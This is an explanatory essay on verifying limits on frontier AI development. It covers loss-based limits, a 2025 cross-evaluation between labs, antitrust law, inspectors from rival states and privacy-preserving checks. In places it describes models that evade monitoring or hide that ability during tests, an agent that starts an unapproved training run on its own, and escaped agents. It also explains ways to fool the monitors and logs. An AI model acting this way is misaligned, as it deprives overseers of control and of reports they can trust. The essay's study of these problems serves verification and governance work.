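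Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. He published OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from the company's own codebase, even though they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. A drop of 0.1 that would have taken four and a half years at the old rate now takes less than eight months, so an auditor who visited once a year could easily arrive after a developer had crossed a limit.

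Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal in full. Developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The proposal doesn't specify who would judge compliance or exactly what the first limit would be.

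Davidmanheim objects that the companies' numbers aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. The companies would still need a common test text, probably held by a mutual auditor, because each currently tests on its own code.

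Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes shared measures and published his company's own loss curve, but names three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

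| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The two measures also diverge for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These cases are strong evidence against ranking closely matched models by loss alone, but weaker evidence against using loss to track large advances, because the models were released in 2024 and 2025 and differed little in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

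The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could manipulate the number. A company usually wants its model to do well on tests, but here it would gain from a worse result. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, says a developer could adjust its training to raise the measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. To detect this, an inspector would have to examine the training data and methods as well as the final number.

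The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise, and some evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Lorica adds Anthropic's concern that developers could use the delay to find better training methods, then make a large jump when the limit rose.

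Pachocki anticipated part of this reply. As Larsen and colleagues note, he lists progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies among his proposal's problems. He also concedes that loss is only distantly related to tests that developers can act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing development, and could be part of a better regime. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case.

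Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers, according to oaoage. The three added measures relate more directly to the dangers than loss does, but they would be harder for a competitor to verify. A model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability during a test. Estimates of research speed rely partly on what employees report. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent estimated that the company's best model made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. A company trying to stay under a limit would have reason to prefer the lower estimate.

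### The 2025 cross-evaluation

Competitors have already tested each other on a small scale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models, and both published the results that August. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so the other could complete the tests.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, made up facts, or schemed against their users.

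Each company reported weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with misuse, and OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. So direct competitors can give each other access to their models and publish unflattering results, at least when both agree to the exercise and the models are already on sale.

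But testing a released model doesn't verify how its developer trained it. Two identical models would give the same answers to every test, even if an employee approved one training run and an agent started the other by itself. Inspectors could tell the runs apart only by checking the scheduler and permission records, and the companies did not inspect each other's training records. The exercise also left out unreleased models, which may be more capable than anything a customer can use and are the ones a secret race would produce.

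### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Even developers that solved the verification problem might break American law by agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the justification.

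Agreements to limit output usually belong in that second group, and a coordinated pause is on its face an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court as saying in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that courts ordinarily condemn such limits as illegal per se. But the Court applied the rule of reason there, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement between its members. It still struck down the limits on televised games. Developers could argue that safe frontier AI also requires some cooperation, but the comparison is imperfect, since companies already sell AI models without an agreement to pause.

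A court that applied the rule of reason might also refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead says a court might be more lenient where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that.

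The risk depends on the form of the pause. The table lists the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme with Felstead's assessment of each.

| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement between competitors |
| Collective agreement | The developers, under terms they have all accepted | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output and illegal per se |
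| Mutual auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Intermediate |
| Legal duty | The legislature, through thresholds in a statute | Largely absent, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The mutual auditor helps because each developer signs only with the auditor. But if one company's failed test requires another to stop work, the contracts together still have the effect of an agreement between the companies. Felstead points out that the same features that make a pause effective, which are commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

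Pachocki's limits fall somewhere between the first two versions. Kaplan describes them as limits that developers could adopt individually, which lowers the risk. But American courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, though similar behaviour alone is not enough. If competitors exchanged data, then announced the same limit and stopped at the same point, a plaintiff could cite this as evidence of an agreement.

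A sympathetic administration could not remove all the risk either. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Felstead thinks the prospect of such lawsuits discourages cooperation whether or not the companies would eventually win. He recommends federal guidance on when courts should judge an arrangement to pause under the rule of reason. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaborations between competitors, and several submissions ask for protection for AI safety work.

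A statute would be simpler. If Congress required developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, they would not need to agree with one another, and public inspectors would check whether their rivals complied. Felstead saw no sign of such a law in June, before the midterm elections and Amodei's proposals for federal speed limits. A statute would still leave out foreign developers, so it could not by itself meet Anthropic's condition that a pause cover several countries.

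Exempting AI companies from antitrust law altogether would be a risky solution, because a few large developers could use a safety pause to keep new competitors out, hold prices up or delay expensive upgrades. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a total market of $30 trillion when Amodei called for slower development. A pause that held every developer at its current capability would preserve the leader's advantage, while a common limit on capability would disadvantage the leader more at first, because it would reach the limit earlier and have to wait while the others caught up.

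Customers would see the same delayed release whether the companies had found a danger or wanted to protect their profits. Felstead therefore favours a narrow exception with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. These could include a failed test confirmed by an independent auditor, a fixed end date for the pause unless the auditor finds the danger still present, and a ban on discussing prices or customers. Smaller developers would also need a way to challenge the test, since the companies best placed to write it are their competitors.

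## The case for inspectors from rival states inside AI laboratories

A federal statute could slow every US developer and still leave the US government unsure what Chinese laboratories are doing. The most direct remedy is whole-lab inspection, a proposal from AI Frontiers under which the United States and China would each send inspectors to work inside the other's frontier developers. The inspectors could visit offices and data centres, examine hardware, and sit beside staff and question them. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code repositories and chip telemetry (continuous measurements of hardware activity). AI Frontiers compares this access to that of a company's chief information security officer, but without the power to operate anything.

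Much of what the inspectors would read already exists. Developers keep logs of experiments and submitted jobs, and AI Frontiers says that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Setting up an inspection might therefore take little more than granting permissions. No team of people could read all the records, so inspectors might direct AI agents to search them for possible violations and pass what they find to a person. AI Frontiers suggests letting inspectors use either the company's agents or outside agents they trust. The company's agents would be a poor choice when the suspected violator is an AI agent.

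An inspector could look for the unapproved training run much as an embedded evaluator could, and could also read the messages the team exchanged that afternoon. AI Frontiers compares hiding a forbidden run from such people to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That is plausible for a large run, but an agent's job of 1,000 chip-hours is less than 0.5% of the 240,000 chip-hours that a cluster of 10,000 chips provides in a day. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors look first at the jobs using the most compute, which would put this one far down the list.

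### Checking limits on research and post-training

Limits on autonomous research are supposed to stop AI systems from designing their successors faster than people can supervise them. An agreement could cap how long agents work without a person and how much compute a company uses to run models internally. It could also forbid agents from starting training runs or authorising releases. Inspectors could check the caps fairly easily by comparing figures in the logs with the limits. For the largest jobs, they would also ask whether the work was research into new capabilities. That takes judgement, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and a developer will usually be able to offer a safety reason for it.

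For post-training, AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors measure how much more capable and efficient a model became. If the gain exceeded the agreed amount, they would have grounds to disallow the model's deployment or the training environments that produced it, though they would depend on the host government to enforce this. They would also check what the datasets teach, because an agreement could list permitted subjects. AI Frontiers suggests safety training, medicine and formally verified code (programs with a mathematical proof that they work as specified). Such a list would be hard to write. For example, a model that learns to produce verified code probably becomes a better programmer in general, and programming is a large part of AI research.

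### Whether only political will is missing

AI Frontiers rejects the premise that no country will accept monitoring that exposes its secrets. It argues that governments that wanted an international slowdown badly enough would put up with inspectors who saw secrets, and that human inspectors need no new technology. People who doubt that a slowdown is possible often rely on this premise. They add that the devices that would protect those secrets cannot yet withstand a determined state, which might fake a chip's workload or extract the keys stored in its hardware. They conclude that an agreement must wait for years of research.

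Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give this argument some support. They find that most of the methods they survey still need years of development, but that physical access to data centres can often replace the missing technology. They assume the political will rather than predict it, starting from a world in which the great powers respond to AI roughly as the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

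AI Frontiers does give a reason to expect such a response. Mass unemployment, terrorists with new weapons or AI agents out of control would harm both countries, wherever the AI came from, so both governments might come under pressure to slow down at the same time. This is a forecast, though, and the two countries might not feel such a shock equally or draw the same conclusion from it.

Political will and technology are also less separate than the argument assumes. Governments can more easily accept an inspection method that reveals less, so better technology reduces the political will an agreement needs. Even if that will appeared suddenly, an agreement would still depend on earlier groundwork. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the challenges of checking AI hardware could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors managed successfully, but only after substantial preparation.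 That preparation includes building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly later.

### Counting chips and talking to staff

Scher and Thiergart design their methods to catch a state that might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They don't expect to make cheating impossible. The aim is to multiply its cost, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Their low-tech scheme for keeping track of AI chips works like this:

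1. Each country declares the data centres that house AI chips, counts the chips and enters their owners and locations in a registry. Owners update the registry when they sell or move chips.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites and confirm that a random sample of the listed chips is there.
3. Between visits, security cameras watch the chips, and guards or barriers control the perimeter. Tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened the equipment.
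4. The registry follows new chips from the factory onwards. Fewer than 20 plants in the world make the most advanced ones.
5. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites, using informants, analysis of power grids and cyber operations.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry would be highly feasible within a year. They prefer to track chips rather than data centres because there are tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, and because several modest sites can train one model together. The main weakness is that millions of AI chips are already in use and no central body has kept track of them. Seals and cameras can also show that someone interfered with a chip, but they cannot prevent it.

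Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal what it is computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools. Whole-lab inspection relies on logs instead, but the company writes those logs and, with its government's help, could keep a second scheduler hidden from inspectors.

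Counting chips helps expose that kind of cheating. Ten thousand chips can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, only 200,000 remain unexplained. That is far too little for a hidden run that occupies thousands of chips for months, but enough for 200 jobs like the agent's. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting. Confirming the 7 million hours is the difficult part, and monitoring devices or cryptographic methods may eventually do it better than people.

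Staff can reveal things that no sensor records, such as a manager's instruction to log a training run as maintenance. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims, including those about models, working practices and chip production. But an engineer who told a rival state's inspector about a hidden run might be prosecuted for espionage at home, so the agreement would have to define which disclosures are lawful and give staff a private way to make them. Older treaties are a poor guide to this. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets inspectors interview anyone who works at a facility, but with representatives of the inspected state in the room.

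### What arms-control inspectors were allowed to do

Supporters of whole-lab inspection often cite arms control, where rivals admitted each other's inspectors. The treaties closely limited what those inspectors could do, as the rights and quotas below show.

| Regime | Inspection rights | Where the comparison with AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, United States and Soviet Union, 1987 | 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for five more; up to 30 resident inspectors at one missile plant in each country | A missile has to leave the plant through a gate, but a model can leave over a network |
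| New START, United States and Russia, 2010 | 18 inspections a year: 10 at bases with deployed weapons, 8 at other sites such as storage depots | Inspectors could count warheads without understanding them, but have to understand an AI project to classify it |
| Nuclear safeguards under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An allowance of 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor; more for plants that handle plutonium or enriched uranium | Diverted uranium leaves a shortfall, but a copied model leaves the original in place |
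| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Challenge inspections at any location, with up to 84 hours inside the perimeter | The host may log off its computers, which in an AI laboratory hold the evidence |

The INF Treaty is the best precedent for permanent inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* describes how thirty Americans lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Two hostile states can evidently tolerate permanent inspectors for a long time. But the Americans watched the factory gate and had no right to read the engineers' correspondence, which AI Frontiers' inspectors would read.

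A treaty can let inspectors check a fact without revealing the secrets around it. Under New START, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. Access can also end easily. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. An interruption that long would be much worse in AI, because several generations of models could appear before inspectors returned.

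Counting chips has most in common with nuclear safeguards, under which the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The maximum inspection time for the most sensitive plants grows with the square root of the amount of material they hold. A plant with 400 effective kilograms (a unit that weights material by its type and enrichment) can get up to 30 × √400, or 600, inspector-days a year, and a plant with four times as much can get only twice as many. An AI agreement could adopt a similar rule, so that the largest clusters get more inspection without using up the whole budget. The precedent is weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, because they are recognised nuclear-weapon states and the IAEA inspects only civilian facilities they have volunteered.

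The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules on managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the claim being checked. A host can't refuse a challenge inspection, though the treaty organisation's executive council can stop one by a three-quarters vote. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit chemical analysis to testing whether a listed substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance another way.

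An AI version might let an inspector choose 20 of a company's 400 projects and read those in full, leaving the rest closed. The company would not know in advance which projects the inspector would pick, so any forbidden project could be discovered. The company would also reveal far fewer secrets than under whole-lab inspection, which may make governments more willing to sign the agreement.

A large drawback of challenge inspections is that a state has to request them, and none did in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to use the right when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual patterns in compute use trigger an inspection automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation.

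### Who would do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues drew on a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 verification mechanisms in arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In April 2026, about 60 people spent two days analysing the centre's data for lessons about AI. *Who Watches?*, by one of the teams (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), sorted the mechanisms by who carried out the inspections. In agreements between two states, 58 of the 61 mechanisms relied on the parties' own inspectors. In agreements among three or more states, 53% relied on the parties' own inspectors, 26% on a body created by the treaty and 21% on another outside body.

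So a US-China agreement with national inspectors would follow the usual pattern, but it would give them less usual access. Chennery and colleagues find that international bodies tend to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other get deeper access to particular items. Inspecting whole labs would give rival states access that is both wide and deep.

The database records what treaties permitted, so it can't show which inspectors caught the most cheating. Many of the 99 mechanisms also come from the same treaties, so there are far fewer than 99 independent cases. States may also have chosen a type of inspector for reasons the database doesn't record. The two teams draw different advice from it. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing laboratories and build towards an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider bilateral exchanges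 insufficient and want a new international organisation that relies mainly on continuous monitoring, with site visits as a backup.

Either kind of inspectorate would struggle to hire. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at the frontier may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation also limits its staff to seven years of service, and the researchers say it already loses expertise as a result. A government could instead borrow engineers from its own developers, but that would bring back the problems of having competitors inspect one another.

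### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Some of the pressure to prepare has come from people who work in AI. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counts over 1,300 signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the same message. Building such tools commits nobody to using them, so a person could sign the statement and still oppose letting Chinese inspectors into American laboratories. The Institute for Progress goes further and recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

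The governments' own agreements are more modest. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after a three-day summit in Washington, both governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither has publicly explained who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

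An incident channel gives a state less access than an inspection right would. If an agent from an American company broke into Chinese systems, officials in Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened and keep Beijing from mistaking it for an attack. But Washington would decide whether to call and what to disclose, and China could ask questions without having any right to read a log or enter a laboratory. The agent's unapproved training run might never come up, because a run that harms nobody outside the company hardly counts as an incident. With an inspection right, Chinese officials could look for the run whether or not Washington had called.

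The later meetings that autumn did not add such a right. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

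Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describe no way to check this promise. Compliance would be unusually hard to inspect. The Oxford Martin School expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in fields such as weapons. Data centres would be easier to inspect because they are large and stay in one place.

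Researchers have got further than governments. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih and colleagues published their paper on US-China verification. Its Chinese co-authors include Song Yuxin, Lu Chuanying, Zhang Xueyu and Wang Dong. All twelve authors agree that verification could widen cooperation between the two countries, and that both sides need research on methods they can trust. The paper does not set out a separate Chinese plan. It sorts the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats them as complementary. Whole-lab inspection would presumably count as oversight.

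The paper doesn't commit Beijing to anything, and it says that practical arrangements will need more testing and discussion with the authorities and industry. Dong, writing separately, favours tests that third parties can repeat and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. A Chinese official could accept all of this and still refuse to admit an American inspector.

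### Secrets and hidden projects

The obvious American objection is that the inspectors would spy. They could read the code and training methods of the companies that the United States most wants to keep ahead, and they might learn where those companies' security is weak. AI Frontiers replies that these secrets are leaking anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal chat, and a foreign state can bribe insiders or hack the network. On this view, if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up.

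That reply is only partly convincing. A stolen file may be incomplete or out of date, and the thief may not understand it. An inspector with lawful access to the whole repository could search for the current version and ask an engineer to explain it. Even if the transfer can't be prevented, inspection could therefore speed it up.

Washington is also moving in the other direction. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. If the US government objects even to renting out chips, it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine its companies' code.

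Whole-lab inspection also covers only the laboratories that inspectors know about. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argues that developers can train models secretly in private data centres, and that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups that work on AI. It also cites the Pentagon's agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks. Those agreements are about using AI, not training it, but they make it fair to ask whether a Chinese inspector could ever enter the classified part of an American company.

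To expose hidden projects, AI Frontiers relies mainly on comparing chips sold with chips declared, which should work best against the largest projects. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret data centres may be effective for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would not rely on it for smaller ones. Hidden projects become harder to detect each year because better algorithms let them reach the same capability with fewer chips.

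The sales records may also become less complete. Bessent says China is buying few of the American chips it is allowed to buy while it tries to build its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. As China's chip industry grows, American inspectors will need access to its chip factories as well as its laboratories.

### Unequal openness

Equal inspection rights would not give the two sides equal knowledge. American AI employees have published a joint statement about the dangers of their work, and journalists and courts reveal more information. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. An engineer in Hangzhou might also be more afraid than one in San Francisco to speak to a foreign inspector.

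This asymmetry makes inspection more valuable to the United States, which has fewer other ways to learn what Chinese developers are doing, though it is usually used as an argument against trusting China. China has more reason to hesitate, since it would give up more secrecy than it would gain in information.

*Local detours on a narrow path* offers China's civil nuclear industry as a partial answer. The IAEA inspects facilities there alongside two Chinese agencies, both part of Party-led ministries. The arrangement still provides technical verification, so inspection can work without an independent national regulator. But China chose which facilities to offer the IAEA, and an AI agreement that let each country choose which laboratories to open would leave out the ones that mattered.

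### Whether a leader gains from restraint

Vice President JD Vance and President Trump have raised different objections to slowing AI development. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vance as saying he didn't know whether the United States would consider a pause, partly because China might not pause too. Inspection directly addresses that worry. Trump's objection is about whether the country should want an agreement at all. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that in September he said the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". If he is right, even perfect proof of Chinese compliance would be no reason to slow down.

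According to War on the Rocks, two rivals would want advance warning of each other's large training runs under three conditions. Both must expect development to continue. Neither can believe that a small, temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly. Each must believe that the disadvantages of a sudden emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of hiding its own work. Trump's remark contradicts the second condition, because he expects the winner's advantage to last.

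Supporters of inspection can reply that a limit on the speed of development would hold both countries back, so the United States would stay ahead unless its secrets reached China faster than before. AI Frontiers adds that if one country refused to agree, the other could use export controls or sabotage to slow its work. That would give China a reason to agree, but it is a risky way to enforce a slowdown, since AI Frontiers itself lists retaliatory sabotage among the dangers of an unrestrained race.

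An American lead in AI offers little protection against some of the risks. An agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could damage American networks even if American models were a year ahead. Bessent says that attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models, and those attacks took place while the United States had the technological lead that he regards as the best defence.

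## The case for checking compliance without exposing secrets

An inspector who reads a developer's job scheduler to find one forbidden training run also sees every permitted run. The files that would show whether a run is forbidden may contain model weights, algorithms and customers' data, and some of the same chips may be used for military work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what a monitor of large computing clusters could learn incidentally: how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national-security work.

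Supporters of privacy-preserving verification argue that rivals will accept lasting inspection only if it reveals little beyond the answer to the agreed question. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also expose weaknesses the state could exploit in a later war. Daley takes this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare.

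History gives the argument some support. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspectors could have helped to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also have spied. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspection. But the governments also disagreed about other things, and the resident inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah show that rivals can live with some intrusion for years, so "only if" is probably too strong.

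Harack thinks software could do much of what human inspectors do now. A person remembers what she sees, but programmers can write code that outputs a verdict and keeps nothing else, and both sides can read the code before it runs. Software can also protect the inspector's secrets, such as a test about biological weapons that contains dangerous knowledge.

A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit of information. A thousand verdicts a month carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, fill two terabytes, so nobody could steal the model through the verdicts. But Daley warns that even narrow reports may reveal something when a rival combines them with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. A series of reports on training runs could show how often a laboratory experiments, and the rival could store the reports to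 analyse later with better AI. If the developer responds by releasing less, the rival has more doubts about compliance and asks for more access. Daley wants a system that lets the inspected party check what each channel collected, kept and disclosed, but he considers it unproven that anyone can build one for AI clusters that would withstand a hostile state.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, an American research organisation, produced the most detailed plan for such a system. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, mainly to find errors and omissions in their analysis. For each method, they worked out how a determined government might get round it and how the inspector could respond. The plan has therefore withstood criticism on paper, which is a weaker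 test than an attack on working equipment.

An inspector has to answer four questions. Did the declared work take place as described? Did it follow the rules? Did the declared data centres do any undeclared work? Are there hidden data centres? A cheater could exploit a weak answer to any one of these, so Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers", each of which an inspector could in principle use to answer all four.

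| Layer | What it observes | Whom the inspector must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data on the chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Some chips have them, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The makers of the taps, which both sides vet | Fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
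| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | The makers and guards of the sensors, and of separate computers that check the declared work | Fit existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Staff who may face pressure to stay silent | Close to ready |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | The interviewers' ability to notice a rehearsed lie | Simple, with precedents |
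| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked systems | The state's own agencies; weaker states must rely on stronger ones | In use, with unclear effectiveness |

Chips could provide the clearest evidence of what they ran. A suitable chip can issue an attestation, a statement that identifies the program it ran and is signed with a secret key in the hardware. The inspector has to trust the chip, which is hard if a rival state's companies designed it. Even reputable hardware has a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

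Taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because they are separate from the AI chips. Engineers can make them simple, and inspectors can replace a faulty one cheaply. But sensors only take measurements from outside the chip, so inspectors have to infer what it is doing and may miss a job small enough to fall within the margin of error. The most precise version would require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

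Baker and colleagues want several layers because they expect each to have weaknesses. The layers can also protect one another. A government would need engineers to fake a power sensor's readings, and any of them might reveal it. But some layers could fail together. Taps and sensors may depend on the same guards and cameras, and all three layers that rely on people lose witnesses as AI takes over engineering work. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and a future model may need far fewer.

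The technical layers still need a lot of development. Researchers need ways to match tapped traffic to a declared job, recognise code that fakes a result, and predict how much power a job should use. They also need tamper-proof enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides can secure. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilots, then inviting the best available attackers to break them, before manufacturing the devices in quantity. They don't estimate the total cost, but they found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million from a programme announced in 2025, which together would buy fewer than 500 AI chips at $30,000 each.

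### One check from start to finish

Suppose a developer declares a two-month training run and the inspector wants to confirm that it used the declared code and data. During the run the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at successive stages of training. Baker and colleagues explain how to check such a run by repeating small parts of it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes equipment that could do the repeating without showing the inspector any files. Together, their proposals would work roughly like this:

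1. The developer computes a hash of the code, the data and each checkpoint, and sends the hashes to the inspector. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the file from the hash or find a second file that matches it.
2. A tap on the network cable separately hashes the traffic that enters and leaves the servers. This gives the inspector a record that the developer did not write.
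3. The inspector picks a random segment of the run, such as the part between checkpoints 412 and 413.
4. The developer loads checkpoint 412, the later checkpoint, the code and the relevant data into a secure facility with no ordinary outside connection. Computers there hash the files and confirm that they match the hashes from the first step.
5. The computers repeat the training from checkpoint 412 and produce their own version of checkpoint 413.
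6. They compare it with the developer's version and release only the verdict.

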